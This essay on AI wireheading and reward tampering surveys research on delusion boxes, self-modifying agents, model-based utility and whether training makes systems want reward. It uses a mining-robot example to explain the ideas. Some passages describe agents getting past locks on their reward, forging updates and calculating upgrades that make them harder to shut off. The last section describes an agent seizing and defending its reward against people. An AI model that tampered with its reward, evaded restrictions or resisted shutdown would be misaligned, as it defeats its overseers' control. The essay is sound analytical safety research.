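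EURISKO gained little from access to the deepest parts of its code. Lenat let the program try to improve its control code, which decides what to work on next, but every change caused bugs. He attributed them to the program's poor grasp of programming and learning. It did somewhat better with smaller pieces of code, where it occasionally saved time by replacing a general test for equality with a faster, stricter one, but most of these substitutions were useless or harmful. Once EURISKO discovered atoms, the basic objects of Lisp, the language it was written in, it could also overwrite parts of them and wreck the system it was running on.

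EURISKO is limited evidence because it was a weak program by later standards and had human help. Lenat went through its results about every 12 hours of running time to remove bad heuristics and reward good ones. When it won a national tournament of the space-battle game in 1981, he credited himself with 60 percent of the victory. A program that understood programming better might have gained a great deal from access to its control code, but it would still have gained nothing useful from being able to credit one rule with another rule's results.

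### Improvement on many levels

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides an AI into levels and considers what the AI could change at each one. This bears on how much a system could improve without any power over its reward.

The lowest level is hardware. Turchin guesses that faster processors might make an AI two to five times as fast in its early stages, while more computers or specialised chips might each bring a gain of 100 to 1,000 times. The next level is learning, which includes reading, training, experiments and the occasional small fact with a large effect, such as the password to the AI's own computer. At the code level, an AI can tune its existing programs, write new modules or replace its "master algorithm", the main principle by which it thinks. The highest level is goals, where an AI might revise its subgoals or reinterpret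 its final goal. Turchin also puts reward hacking on this level and expects that an AI would probably halt after doing it.

Of all these changes, only some of those on the level of goals involve the reward. With its scale locked away, the mining robot could still install faster processors, study geology and rewrite its planner. Turchin also lists what an AI needs before it can start improving itself: a model of itself, access to its own source code along with the ability to understand it, and the conclusion that its goal calls for self-improvement. Control over its reward is not on the list. (If the reward program sits among the rest of the source code, access to one brings access to the other, as it did in EURISKO. But designers can store the two separately.)

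Turchin also claims that an AI might not need recursive self-improvement at all. Gains on each level diminish, but he counts around 30 sublevels, and gains on different sublevels may multiply. For example, if each of the 30 offered a single improvement of 20 percent and all of them multiplied, the total would be 1.2^30, or about 237 times the starting level. He concludes that an AI could become at least a mild superintelligence this way, without using any improvement to find the next. If he is right, premise 1 is false for that degree of superintelligence, because the AI could leave much of itself unchanged.

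The calculation depends heavily on whether the gains are independent. If the 30 sublevels overlapped so much that only five gains multiplied, the total gain would be about 2.5 times. It is also unclear what the number would measure, since Turchin insists that intelligence is not a single quantity, and a machine that thinks 237 times as fast is not 237 times as good at everything. His best example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed the best human players after several hours of training, without any recursion, but it did so only at board games, far short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". Turchin's argument makes it plausible that an AI could get well past the human level in some respects without rewriting every part of itself, but it gives less reason to think that such an AI could become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

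Turchin's discussion of testing gives another reason to keep the score out of the system's reach, because a system that improves through many small gains needs reliable scores. To confirm that a new version of a chess program plays 1 percent better, he writes, a programmer has to run more than 10,000 games against the old version, which might end with 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even 10,000 games are too few, since if the two versions were equally good and never drew, the new one would do at least this well by luck about one time in six. If the new version could also change one game in every hundred from a recorded loss to a recorded win, it would gain 100 false wins, twice the surplus of 50 that came from better play.

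### Getting past the lock

A defender of premise 2 can accept all this and still doubt that any lock would hold. Turchin lists "removal of restrictions" among the ways an AI might rewrite its code, since it may try to switch off the control systems around it. A planner treats a lock like any other obstacle. For robot A, which maximises its reward, a locked door lowers the value of jamming the scale only by the time and risk of breaking in. Turchin suggests a second restriction that comes into force when the AI breaks the first, or code that makes the AI shut itself down. These would add to the time or risk of breaking in, but the planner could weigh them in the same way.

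Whether a robot has a reason to break a lock, however, depends on what the lock protects. Robot B wants ore, so it has no reason to break into the scale room. But it does have a reason to break a lock on its planner's code, because a better planner would get it more ore. Both robots therefore have a reason to break a lock that blocks improvement, while only Robot A has a reason to break a lock on the scale. Designers who want to allow improvement and prevent tampering are in a better position than designers who want to prevent both.

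Many ways of getting around a lock involve acting on the outside world. The robot could drill through the wall of the scale room or send its manufacturer's update system a forged update. A program confined to a video game might exploit a bug like the one in Super Mario World. Some instruments cannot be locked up because they consist partly of people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more likes. If designers use likes to measure whether content is useful, users are part of the sensor, and the algorithm is continually acting on them.

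The paper notes that an agent can tamper with its reward when it acts in the same environment in which that reward is computed. Designers could therefore protect the robot's reward program by running it on a computer on another planet, where no drill could reach it. They could not move the scale out of reach, because it has to touch the ore. The mechanism that computes a reward is generally easier to isolate than the sensor that supplies its data, so input tampering is the harder of the two kinds to rule out.

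A stricter form of isolation confines the agent to a simulation. If a chess program's moves affect only a simulated board, they cannot alter the code that keeps score, however good the program becomes, unless the simulation has a flaw. But confinement also limits what a system can learn. Turchin points out that an AI has to learn certain facts through experiments rather than from theory, and that an AI below superintelligence needs practical experience to find out how good its model of the world is.

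This suggests a better argument for the dependence thesis than premise 1 offers. A system may not need to rewrite its senses to improve, but it may need to act freely in the world to learn, and its senses are part of that world. The arm that drills test holes can also reach the scale. The strength of this argument depends on how much freedom the system needs, since a robot could explore a whole mine while a guard watched the one small room that holds the scale.

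A robot that builds a better robot has complete power over the new robot's reward and senses, because it has to choose the new robot's scale and write its reward program. It does not thereby gain power over its own reward and senses, so building successors does not make premise 2 unavoidable, though it may seem to at first. Suppose robot A, whose own scale is still locked away, builds a robot whose scale is permanently jammed at 500. The new robot has no reason to dig, so it brings back no ore, and robot A's reading does not change. As long as robot A's reward depends on an accurate scale, robot A has a reason to give its successors accurate scales too.

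### Before or after superintelligence

If no lock can hold against a superintelligence, then every superintelligent AI would have power over its own reward and senses, as premises 1 and 2 imply. But it might not have needed this power to become superintelligent. An accountant who has learned enough to audit a company could also falsify its books, but she didn't have to falsify any books to learn accountancy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes the power to tamper as something that comes with ability. The 2021 version states that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and that the problem would probably become more common as agents improved.

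Preventing an AI from altering its reward or senses stops it short of superintelligence only if the ability to alter them is a precondition for superintelligence. If that ability is a consequence of superintelligence, the AI will improve its planner, hardware and knowledge while the restriction holds, and will eventually be able to remove it.

If every superintelligent AI can falsify its inputs, then no AI that is unable to falsify them is superintelligent, whether the superintelligence or the ability to falsify comes first. This does not prove the dependence argument, because "unable" applies at a particular time. An AI that cannot tamper with its inputs today may become superintelligent later and be able to tamper by then. The inference rules out only an AI that still cannot tamper once it is superintelligent.

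Even that case may be possible. Bostrom defines superintelligence by intellectual performance, and an intellect can greatly exceed ours without having access to everything. A superintelligence whose only output is a list of mathematical proofs, checked by a small and correct program on a sealed computer, might have no way to affect the checker except by finding proofs. It might still persuade the people who read its output to open the computer, so its designers would also have to control who reads the output and what those readers can do. Nobody has shown whether any such arrangement would hold against a superintelligence.

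A self-improving AI would have to earn its reward until the lock failed. How far it got by then would depend on which grew faster, its general ability or its ability to break that particular lock. The robot might become an excellent geologist long before it learned to pick the lock, or it might find the key on its first day.

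## Which agents would falsify their own reward if they could

Suppose the mining robot finds the key to the scale room, understands that it could jam the scale, and knows nobody is watching. Whether it jams the scale depends on what it counts as success. According to premise 3 it will, because jamming the scale is easier than digging, but researchers have analysed several kinds of idealised agent and found that some of them would not cheat.

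### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagined agents with complete control over their own inputs in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the best action given its prior beliefs but needs more computation than any real machine could do. Everything such an agent observes first passes through a "delusion box". At each step, the agent acts on the world and sends the box a program that turns the world's real output into the agent's observation. The program initially passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that reports whatever the agent likes. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be sure enough that the box exists. They compare four agents with different aims.

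The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it programs the box to report 1 every time. Ring and Orseau calculated how confident the agent has to be that the box exists before it does this. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box is real and at worst 0 if it isn't. Honest work is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), assuming the agent would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will cheat by the time it is 67 percent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will cheat by 91 percent.

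The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as early as possible, because each step of delay halves the goal's value. It can tell whether it has reached the goal only from its observations. If honest work would take ten steps and the box could produce the right observations in three, the box is the better choice once the agent thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to make its observations monotonous.

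Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids using the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many as possible of the worlds it might be in. The box shows only what the agent has programmed it to show, so the agent learns nothing from it about the world outside.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave in much the same way. They note that being a Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the box, which is part of the environment rather than the machine's software.

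The fact that three of the four agents cheat is weaker support for premise 3 than it may seem, because the four are not a sample of the agents that people might build. The three that cheat all measure their success entirely by what they observe, which makes them versions of robot A, which maximises the reading on its scale. The results don't show what robot B, whose goal is the ore itself, would do with a delusion box.

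### Judging a change of goal

An agent might also rewrite the function that evaluates its observations instead of altering the observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their utility function with any other at every step. This deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do. If an agent with that much power still refuses to use it, a weaker one should refuse too.

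The outcome depends on how the agent works out the value of a plan. Let *u* be its present utility function and *π* its present policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions. If it modifies itself, it may have a different function, *u*ₖ, by the time it scores step *k*, and a different policy, *π*ₖ, may be choosing its actions. Let *x*ₖ be everything the agent has done and observed up to step *k*, leaving out the modifications themselves. Finally, let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The agent could then value a plan in any of these ways, adding up over all future steps:

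- **Hedonistic:** E[Σ γᵏ *u*ₖ(*x*ₖ)], assuming that *π* chooses every action
- **Ignorant:** E[Σ γᵏ *u*(*x*ₖ)], assuming that *π* chooses every action
- **Realistic:** E[Σ γᵏ *u*(*x*ₖ)], assuming that *π*ₖ chooses the action at step *k*

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that returns 1 for everything, because this guarantees the highest possible total whatever happens in the world. That total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it reset its own utility function by entering a command instead of a move.

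An ignorant agent uses its current function but wrongly predicts that modifying itself won't change its behavior, so it rates modifying itself and staying the same as equally good. It has no incentive to falsify anything, though it might ruin its own software by accident.

The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how its modified self would behave. A realistic chess player would not send the command that sets its utility to 1. It would foresee that its modified self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games, so its present function, which counts wins, would rate that future lower.

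Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal according to its original utility function. The agent can still modify itself, for instance to compute faster, but its modifications do no harm as judged by that original function.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, that nobody else modifies it, and that neither its observations nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually gets into, so a later policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that never come up. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original standard, since that standard defines them. The theorem adds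 that such an agent can have unlimited access to its own goals and still leave them effectively intact, so premise 3 is not true of every possible agent.

A footnote in the paper notes that although the theorem shows a realistic chess player will not change what it counts as a win, the player might still tamper with the program that reports the state of the board. Similarly, a realistic version of robot A has a reason to jam its scale but no reason to edit its utility function, because that function ranks outcomes by the reading on the scale. A hedonistic robot B would also be unsafe, because it could replace its interest in ore with a utility function that anything satisfies. An agent that refuses both kinds of tampering has to judge the future by its present utility function, and that function has to be about something other than its own readings.

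### Ten years at the mine

Suppose the robot has ten years to work and a gauge that keeps a running total of the ore. It is considering whether to mine with its present equipment, upgrade itself first, or rewrite the gauge and do nothing else.

| Plan | Ore mined (tonnes) | Gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mine as it is | 100 | 100 |
| Upgrade, then mine | 180 | 180 |
| Rewrite the gauge | 0 | 1,000 |

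An agent that maximises the gauge reading rewrites the gauge, because that gives a reading of 1,000 rather than 180. An agent that values ore upgrades itself, because that produces more ore (180, against 100 or 0). The two agents can be equally intelligent and agree on every number in the table, but they choose differently because one ranks the options by gauge reading and the other by ore.

How easy it is to tamper with the gauge has little effect on whether an agent would do it. If tampering could raise the reading only to 150, while honest mining could still raise it to 180, an agent that maximises the reading would upgrade itself and mine. The risk of failure also matters. Suppose again that tampering can produce a reading of 1,000, but that it might fail and leave the robot with a reading of zero. The expected reading from tampering is then 1,000 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of success,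 and it exceeds the 180 from upgrading and mining only if *p* is above 18 percent. Premise 3 should therefore be that an agent will falsify its reward if it cares about the reward as such and expects more of it from tampering than from work.

If the gauge is out of reach but the robot can still upgrade itself, the last row of the table disappears and both agents upgrade. If the robot could not upgrade without having power over its gauge, as premises 1 and 2 imply, locking the gauge would remove the last two rows, and both agents would mine 100 tonnes with the equipment they have.

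### The case that goals protect themselves

Some writers think most advanced AIs would be like robot B rather than robot A. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. He allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals.

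Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Omohundro's main example, a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win. The machine keeps count of its wins in a part of its memory, and it could simply increase the count. But if its internal model correctly represents games and winning, it will predict that spending its time increasing the count would not win it more games. The plan therefore rates poorly under the machine's own utility function, and Omohundro expects the machine to work hard to prevent it.

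Yampolskiy, following Omohundro, compares wireheading to counterfeiting. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but a forger makes money without providing either. Students who change their grades in the school's computer do something similar. Yampolskiy calls what they produce counterfeit utility. Omohundro's chess machine would gain nothing from it, just as someone who wanted to feed a village would gain nothing from forging a receipt for grain.

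Daniel Dewey, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, extended the argument to sensors. An agent that tampers with its sensors will usually have evidence of it, because its history includes its own actions. A well-designed utility function would account for this by treating later readings as unreliable. Robot B would remember jamming the scale, so it could learn nothing about the ore from a reading of 500.

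The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed how such an agent might work. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent calculate utility in two steps. It first uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment, *q*. It then computes utility from the states of that model, weighted by how likely they are:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

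Here *h* is the agent's history, and *z* is one sequence of hidden states the model might have gone through. An observation affects utility only as evidence about *z*.

Hibbard tests this on two very small worlds that contain a delusion box. In one, a switch is randomly set to on or off every fourth step and keeps its position in between. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It normally sees the switch, but it can use the delusion box to overwrite what it sees. If it keeps watching the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it can only guess and its average falls to 0.5, so it does not use the box.

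The agent refuses to use the box because it needs accurate observations to act well. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have nothing more to gain from observing. It would then have no particular motive to use the box or to avoid it.

Hibbard also proves a result about self-modification that resembles the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. His version is weaker because his agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition, so their result also holds for agents that break ties arbitrarily.

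Hibbard uses two examples to show that such agents can avoid deluding themselves, but acknowledges that he has not proved this for any broad class. The designers also have to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model, and hope the description matches something in it. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health among the structures it has learned. The method fails if it can't, or if it finds the wrong man.

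Advanced AIs also might not have utility functions to protect. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, uses humans as a counterexample. People do not maximise expected utility, and few try to become more rational. If an AI could have any motivation a human can have, some AIs would presumably lack the drives Omohundro describes.

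People sometimes wirehead, for example by taking drugs. Yampolskiy argues that this happens because they have no explicit utility function and pick up their goals more or less arbitrarily, so people with a cause they would never give up are the least susceptible. He supports this mainly with famous examples such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, which are weak evidence. But if he is right, an AI with a loose collection of half-formed goals might be more likely to wirehead than a chess program whose only goal is to win.

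### Yampolskiy's doubts

Yampolskiy reports a consensus among researchers that agents able to foresee the consequences of wireheading will avoid it, but he thinks the problem remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

Yampolskiy's main objection is that no agent can foresee consequences perfectly. Yudkowsky had argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because the present Gandhi does not want anyone killed. Yampolskiy replies that in real life Gandhi would not know what the pill did, and could analyse its ingredients and still be wrong about its effect. An agent that judged changes to its reward function with 99 percent accuracy would get one decision in a hundred wrong. Yampolskiy concludes that a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go wrong as soon as someone switched it on.

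If the mistakes were independent, the chance of making none would drop below half after 69 decisions. But a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second need not use them to consider changes to its reward function. It might consider one such change a year, or none, and still improve its planner and its drill. Also, an agent that wrongly rejects a harmless change keeps its goal and misses only a small improvement. The calculation shows that an agent that constantly rewrites its goals is in danger, much as Eubanks thought, and gives a cautious agent a reason to leave them alone.

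Even where the objection succeeds, it supports a different claim from premise 3, because Gandhi takes the pill by mistake. According to premise 3, he would take it on purpose, since being satisfied with murder is easier than preventing it. A robot that corrupts its own goal by accident might end up with any other goal, and only some of those would make it stop working.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its real purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself an easy one. It is hard to see why it would, because a realistic agent compares plans using its present utility function, which is about ore or chess rather than goals in general. Understanding why it wants ore would not make it want something else. This objection does not apply to an agent that already had a vaguer aim, such as "succeed at whatever you are trying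 to do".

### The map and the record

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference between robots A and B into two formulas. Let *a* be an action, *s* the state it leads to, *r* the reward the agent observes, and *B* the agent's beliefs. The values of the action are:

- for an agent that maximises reward: Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *B*(*r* | *s*) × *r*
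- for an agent that maximises utility: Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

The observed reward does not appear in the second formula, so expecting a high reading cannot make a plan look better. But the agent has to evaluate *u* itself, so *s* can only be the state as the agent represents it. Robot B has no direct access to the mine, and its goal refers to ore on a map of the mine in its memory. In the LessWrong exchange about the paperclip maker, Dmytry objected that a machine able to edit its map can reach any goal that way.

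Vladimir_Nesov answers that a map can keep an event separate from the record of it. Robot B's map, for example, could have one entry for the ore in the hopper and another for what its memory will record about the ore. When the robot considers changing its memory to read 180 tonnes, it consults its current map, which predicts no ore and a memory that wrongly reads 180. The robot ranks plans by the ore they produce, so it rejects this one. If someone forced the change on it, the robot would be content afterwards, but it does not consider that future contentment when it chooses.

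Hibbard's switch shows how an agent could learn to make this distinction without having it built in. If the agent overwrites its view for a step or two and then stops, it finds the switch in the same position as before, so something other than its view must have stored that position. The simplest model that fits has one variable for the switch and another for what the agent sees, and the two match unless the agent interferes. By experimenting with the delusion box, the agent learns that the box is useless to it because it changes only what the agent sees.

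In an essay on wireheading, Tomasik (2014) argues that whether an agent cheats depends on which standards it uses to rate an action. An agent that uses the standards it will have *after* acting can choose to rewrite them so that the action gets the highest rating. The hedonistic agent works this way. An agent that uses the standards it has *before* acting cannot cheat so easily. Tomasik adds that the designers should keep the agent from choosing actions that interfere with its beliefs, but he recognizes that this restriction cannot last, because an AI that wants to become smarter will eventually have to change how it forms beliefs. It would then have to check each change using its old way of forming them.

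That check could fail gradually. Yampolskiy points out that an agent may have to revise its basic concepts as it learns, and that a clever one might do so in a way that disables part of its reward mechanism. Suppose the mining robot studies geology and revises its concept of ore every few months. Each revision might look like an improvement by the standard of the one before, yet the robot could end up counting gravel as ore without ever deciding to cheat. Its map would still have separate entries for the ore and the record, but the ore entry would no longer refer to what the designers meant.

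Separating the event from the record therefore answers the claim that an agent with an internal map *must* deceive itself, but it does not guarantee that the map is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this and adds that an agent with a bad map has simpler problems than wireheading, like those of a person who may shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

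### From sweetness to sugar

Robots A and B are at opposite ends of a continuum that Tomasik describes, from simple rewards, which depend on raw inputs, to rewards that depend on detailed beliefs about the world. The nerve cells that make sugar taste good to an animal already contain a crude model of the world, in which sweet things are nutritious. This model wrongly treats a convincing artificial sweetener as nutritious. A better model includes the facts that sweeteners exist, that the packet is labelled "artificial" and that such labels are usually accurate. An animal that used this better model to decide how much it had gained from a meal would not be fooled by the sweetener.

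Simple agents may falsify their reward without knowing it. Tomasik imagines a light-seeking robot that spends its life pressed against a light bulb, with no plan to deceive itself and no idea that there is anything else to want. More sophisticated agents could understand how to cheat and therefore also what they would lose. Tomasik uses a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. Someone who cares only about her own happiness has a reason to plug herself in, but someone who also cares about her children does not, because she can foresee that nobody would be looking after them.

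This reverses part of Eubanks's story, in which intelligence brings a machine closer to self-deception. Eubanks is right about robot A, which wants a high reading, because a smarter agent finds more ways to produce one. But robot B wants ore. More intelligence gives it a more detailed map, and counterfeits that would have fooled it before stop working, so it becomes less likely to falsify its inputs.

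Tomasik is not sure of his conclusion that wireheading would be uncommon. He had heard of actual AIs that wireheaded, and he thought it might be more common than armchair reasoning suggests. A difference between people and machines also counts against his conclusion. He points out that people cannot change their beliefs at will, because their brains have no wiring from deliberate control to the connections that store beliefs. A machine with write access to its own memory would not have this protection, so whether it used that access to wirehead would depend on its goals.

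Designers may also find it hard to build anything near the far end of the range. Everitt and Hutter note that if the agent represents the world in a neural network that people cannot read, nobody can easily write a utility function that refers to the right part of it. Designers could instead let the agent learn its utility function from evidence, such as rewards from a human judge, but the agent might then tamper with the evidence until it pointed to a utility function that was easy to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter show that the simplest agent of this type values actions exactly as a reward maximiser would.

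One proposed restriction has the agent keep two sets of beliefs, one about the reward it will observe in a given state and one about how good that state is likely to be. The agent may take an action only if both sets assign the same probabilities to the rewards in every state the action might lead to. Suppose a chess program cannot yet tell which positions are wins, so it gives each of three possible rewards a probability of one third. It also predicts that a jammed sensor would report a win with probability 1. The program may not jam the sensor, because the two probabilities differ.

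Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk there should change what you believe, but deciding to look should not. An agent that jams its sensor is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes. Under the restriction, the formula for an action's value no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent has no incentive to falsify it. They leave open how to give an agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever its sensors are accurate.

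### What training produces

A theorist gave each of these agents its goal. Developers who train a neural network with rewards do not write down its goal, so they can't look up whether they have built robot A or robot B. Training a system on reward does not necessarily make it want reward, as robot A does.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected this assumption in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was writing about a common family of training methods, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the button strengthens habits such as picking up rubbish when it comes into view. Later the robot may become clever enough to predict that if it pressed the button, it would strengthen its own habit of pressing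 buttons. Turner sees no reason why it would want that, because its training has strengthened its interest in rubbish and never an interest in the button.

On this view, reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system need not care about reward. A trained mining robot might care about ore, digging, or the sound of rocks in the hopper. Turner's argument shows only that training does not automatically make the robot care about the reward gauge, not that the robot would care about the right thing.

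Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects the opposite in the systems that worry him most. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he considers an AI that plans using a learned model of the world and receives its reward when someone presses a button on the wall. He thinks such a system would generally come to want people to press the button, much as a person or an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. The AI could then realize that it would get more presses by taking control of the button itself, which Byrnes considers one of the obvious dangers of this approach.

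Turner and Byrnes are partly describing different machines. In Turner's example, reward leaves the AI with habits related to rubbish. Byrnes's AI continually updates its estimate of how good each imagined outcome would be. If every reward follows a button press, the AI soon places a high value on the idea of a press. It can then make new plans to cause presses, including plans that nobody has rewarded.

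Turner and Byrnes would probably agree that if a mining robot rewarded according to a gauge reading stumbled against the gauge during training and the reading shot up, the training would strengthen whatever had made it stumble. They disagree about a robot that has only ever earned its readings by digging and then works out that it could rewrite the gauge. Turner thinks the robot may well understand this possibility and have no interest in it. Byrnes would expect the robot to be tempted if it had come to associate reward with the reading more than with the ore, and digging alone would not have taught it which of the two to pursue, since digging produces both.

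## Whether an agent that controls its own reward stops improving

Suppose robot A has jammed its scale so that it reads 500 every day, whether or not the robot digs. According to premise 4, the robot now has no use for intelligence. Eubanks's robot took itself apart at this stage, and the machine in *Artificial intelligence wireheading* stopped pursuing anything except its reward.

However, jamming the scale does not change the robot's planner. It still predicts the readings each plan would produce and picks the plan with the highest total. An inspector may notice that no ore is coming up and repair the scale, the battery may fail, or the owners may scrap the robot. Any of these would lower the total, so the planner would tend to favor plans that prevent them.

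### The addict's supply

Bostrom gives this reply in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compares an AI that controls its own reward to a drug addict, who always has to secure the next supply. He uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI that turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at people's expense.

Bostrom thinks even a modest goal could have this result. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

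Robot A is in a similar position. Its reading is at the maximum, but the robot cannot be certain that it will stay there. A second battery would lower the risk of a power cut, and a third would lower it a little further. With a better planner, the robot might foresee threats that it now misses. Improving its planner would be self-improvement, so premise 4 is false of any agent that would do this.

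*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, quotes a different view from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and thinks the urge to dominate comes from natural selection rather than from intelligence. Bostrom's argument only requires robot A to want a reading of 500 next year and expect people to interfere with it, not to have an urge to dominate.

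### What an upgrade is worth

Whether an agent should bother to protect its reward depends on what the protection costs. Take an agent that holds its reward at the maximum of 1 a year and has a 10 percent chance, at the end of each year, that someone shuts it off for good. If it does nothing about this, it can expect a total of:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

It could instead spend two years without reward, working on upgrades that make it harder to shut off. It has an 81 percent chance (0.9²) of surviving those two years. If the upgrades cut the yearly risk to 1 percent, it can then expect 100 years of reward (1/0.01). The plan is therefore worth 0.81 × 100 = 81 years of reward, about eight times as much as staying idle.

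This changes if the agent is impatient. Suppose it values each year's reward half as much as the previous year's. Staying idle is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. If the agent upgrades first, its first reward arrives after two years, when it counts for only a quarter as much. Upgrading is therefore worth only about 0.4 in total, so the agent stays idle.

| How the agent values future reward | Stay idle | Upgrade for two years |
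|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 10 | 81 |
| Each year counts 5 percent less than the last | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| Each year counts half as much as the last | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Only the next 10 years count | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Only the next 20 years count | 8.8 | 13.4 |

With these risks, upgrading is the better plan for any agent that discounts the future by less than about 12 percent a year, or that looks ahead at least 11 years without discounting.

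The example also assumes that the agent has to give up its reward while it upgrades. Robot A would not have to, because its scale stays jammed while it works on its planner. With full reward during the two years of upgrading, even the agent that values each year half as much as the one before would do slightly better by upgrading (1.85 against 1.82). Only an agent with almost no interest in the future would have no reason to upgrade.

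A ceiling on the reward limits how far the agent goes. An agent that can earn at most 1 a year and discounts future reward by 5 percent a year can never expect a total above 1/0.05, or 20, even if nobody can shut it off. Suppose it has already cut its yearly risk of being shut off to 1 percent and can cut it to 0.1 percent with two more years of unrewarded work. This would raise its expected total from 16.8 to 17.4, so it does the work. A third round, taking another two years to cut the risk to 0.01 percent, would lower the total from 19.6 to 18.0, so it stops. Premise 4 is right that this agent eventually stops improving but wrong about when, because the agent stops only once it is very hard to shut off, which may be long after it took control of its reward.

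How intelligent the agent would be when it stopped improving depends on its surroundings. On an asteroid that nobody visits, a robot might make itself almost perfectly safe with a few spare batteries. If a whole civilisation wanted to shut it off, it might have to become superintelligent to be as safe.

If the reward has no ceiling, the agent has a more direct reason to gather resources. If the reward is a number in the agent's memory, each extra binary digit doubles the largest number the memory can hold. An agent that wanted the largest possible number would therefore want more hardware, though hardware that only stores digits would not make it smarter.

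Discounting does not necessarily bring all such efforts to an end. Rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing today, but Bostrom points out that whatever the agent would give up then to earn them is discounted by the same factor. If it is worth sending out a space probe to gather resources today, it can still be worth sending one out in 100 million years. Discounting can stop an upgrade from being worthwhile, as it does in the third round above, but a worthwhile upgrade does not become less so merely because the agent gets the chance to make it later.

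### Six assumptions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) connects taking control of a reward with defending it. The paper considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. When people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

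The mining robot could explain its rewards by the ore or by the scale's reading, whatever causes that reading. The rewards it gets for digging ore fit both explanations. If it fills the hopper with gravel once and still gets a reward, it learns that the reward doesn't depend on ore. No experiment could rule out the scale's reading in the same way, because every reward follows a reading.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

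1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of explanations for how its environment works at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers want, such as that rewards depend on ore.
4. It can test the two explanations against each other, and the test is cheap whichever of them is true.
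5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent discovers that it can get reward without doing what people want. The fifth implies that it can probably take control of the reward, and the sixth implies that it can keep control when people try to take it back. If it plans for the long term, it can always use more resources to make its reward a little safer. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

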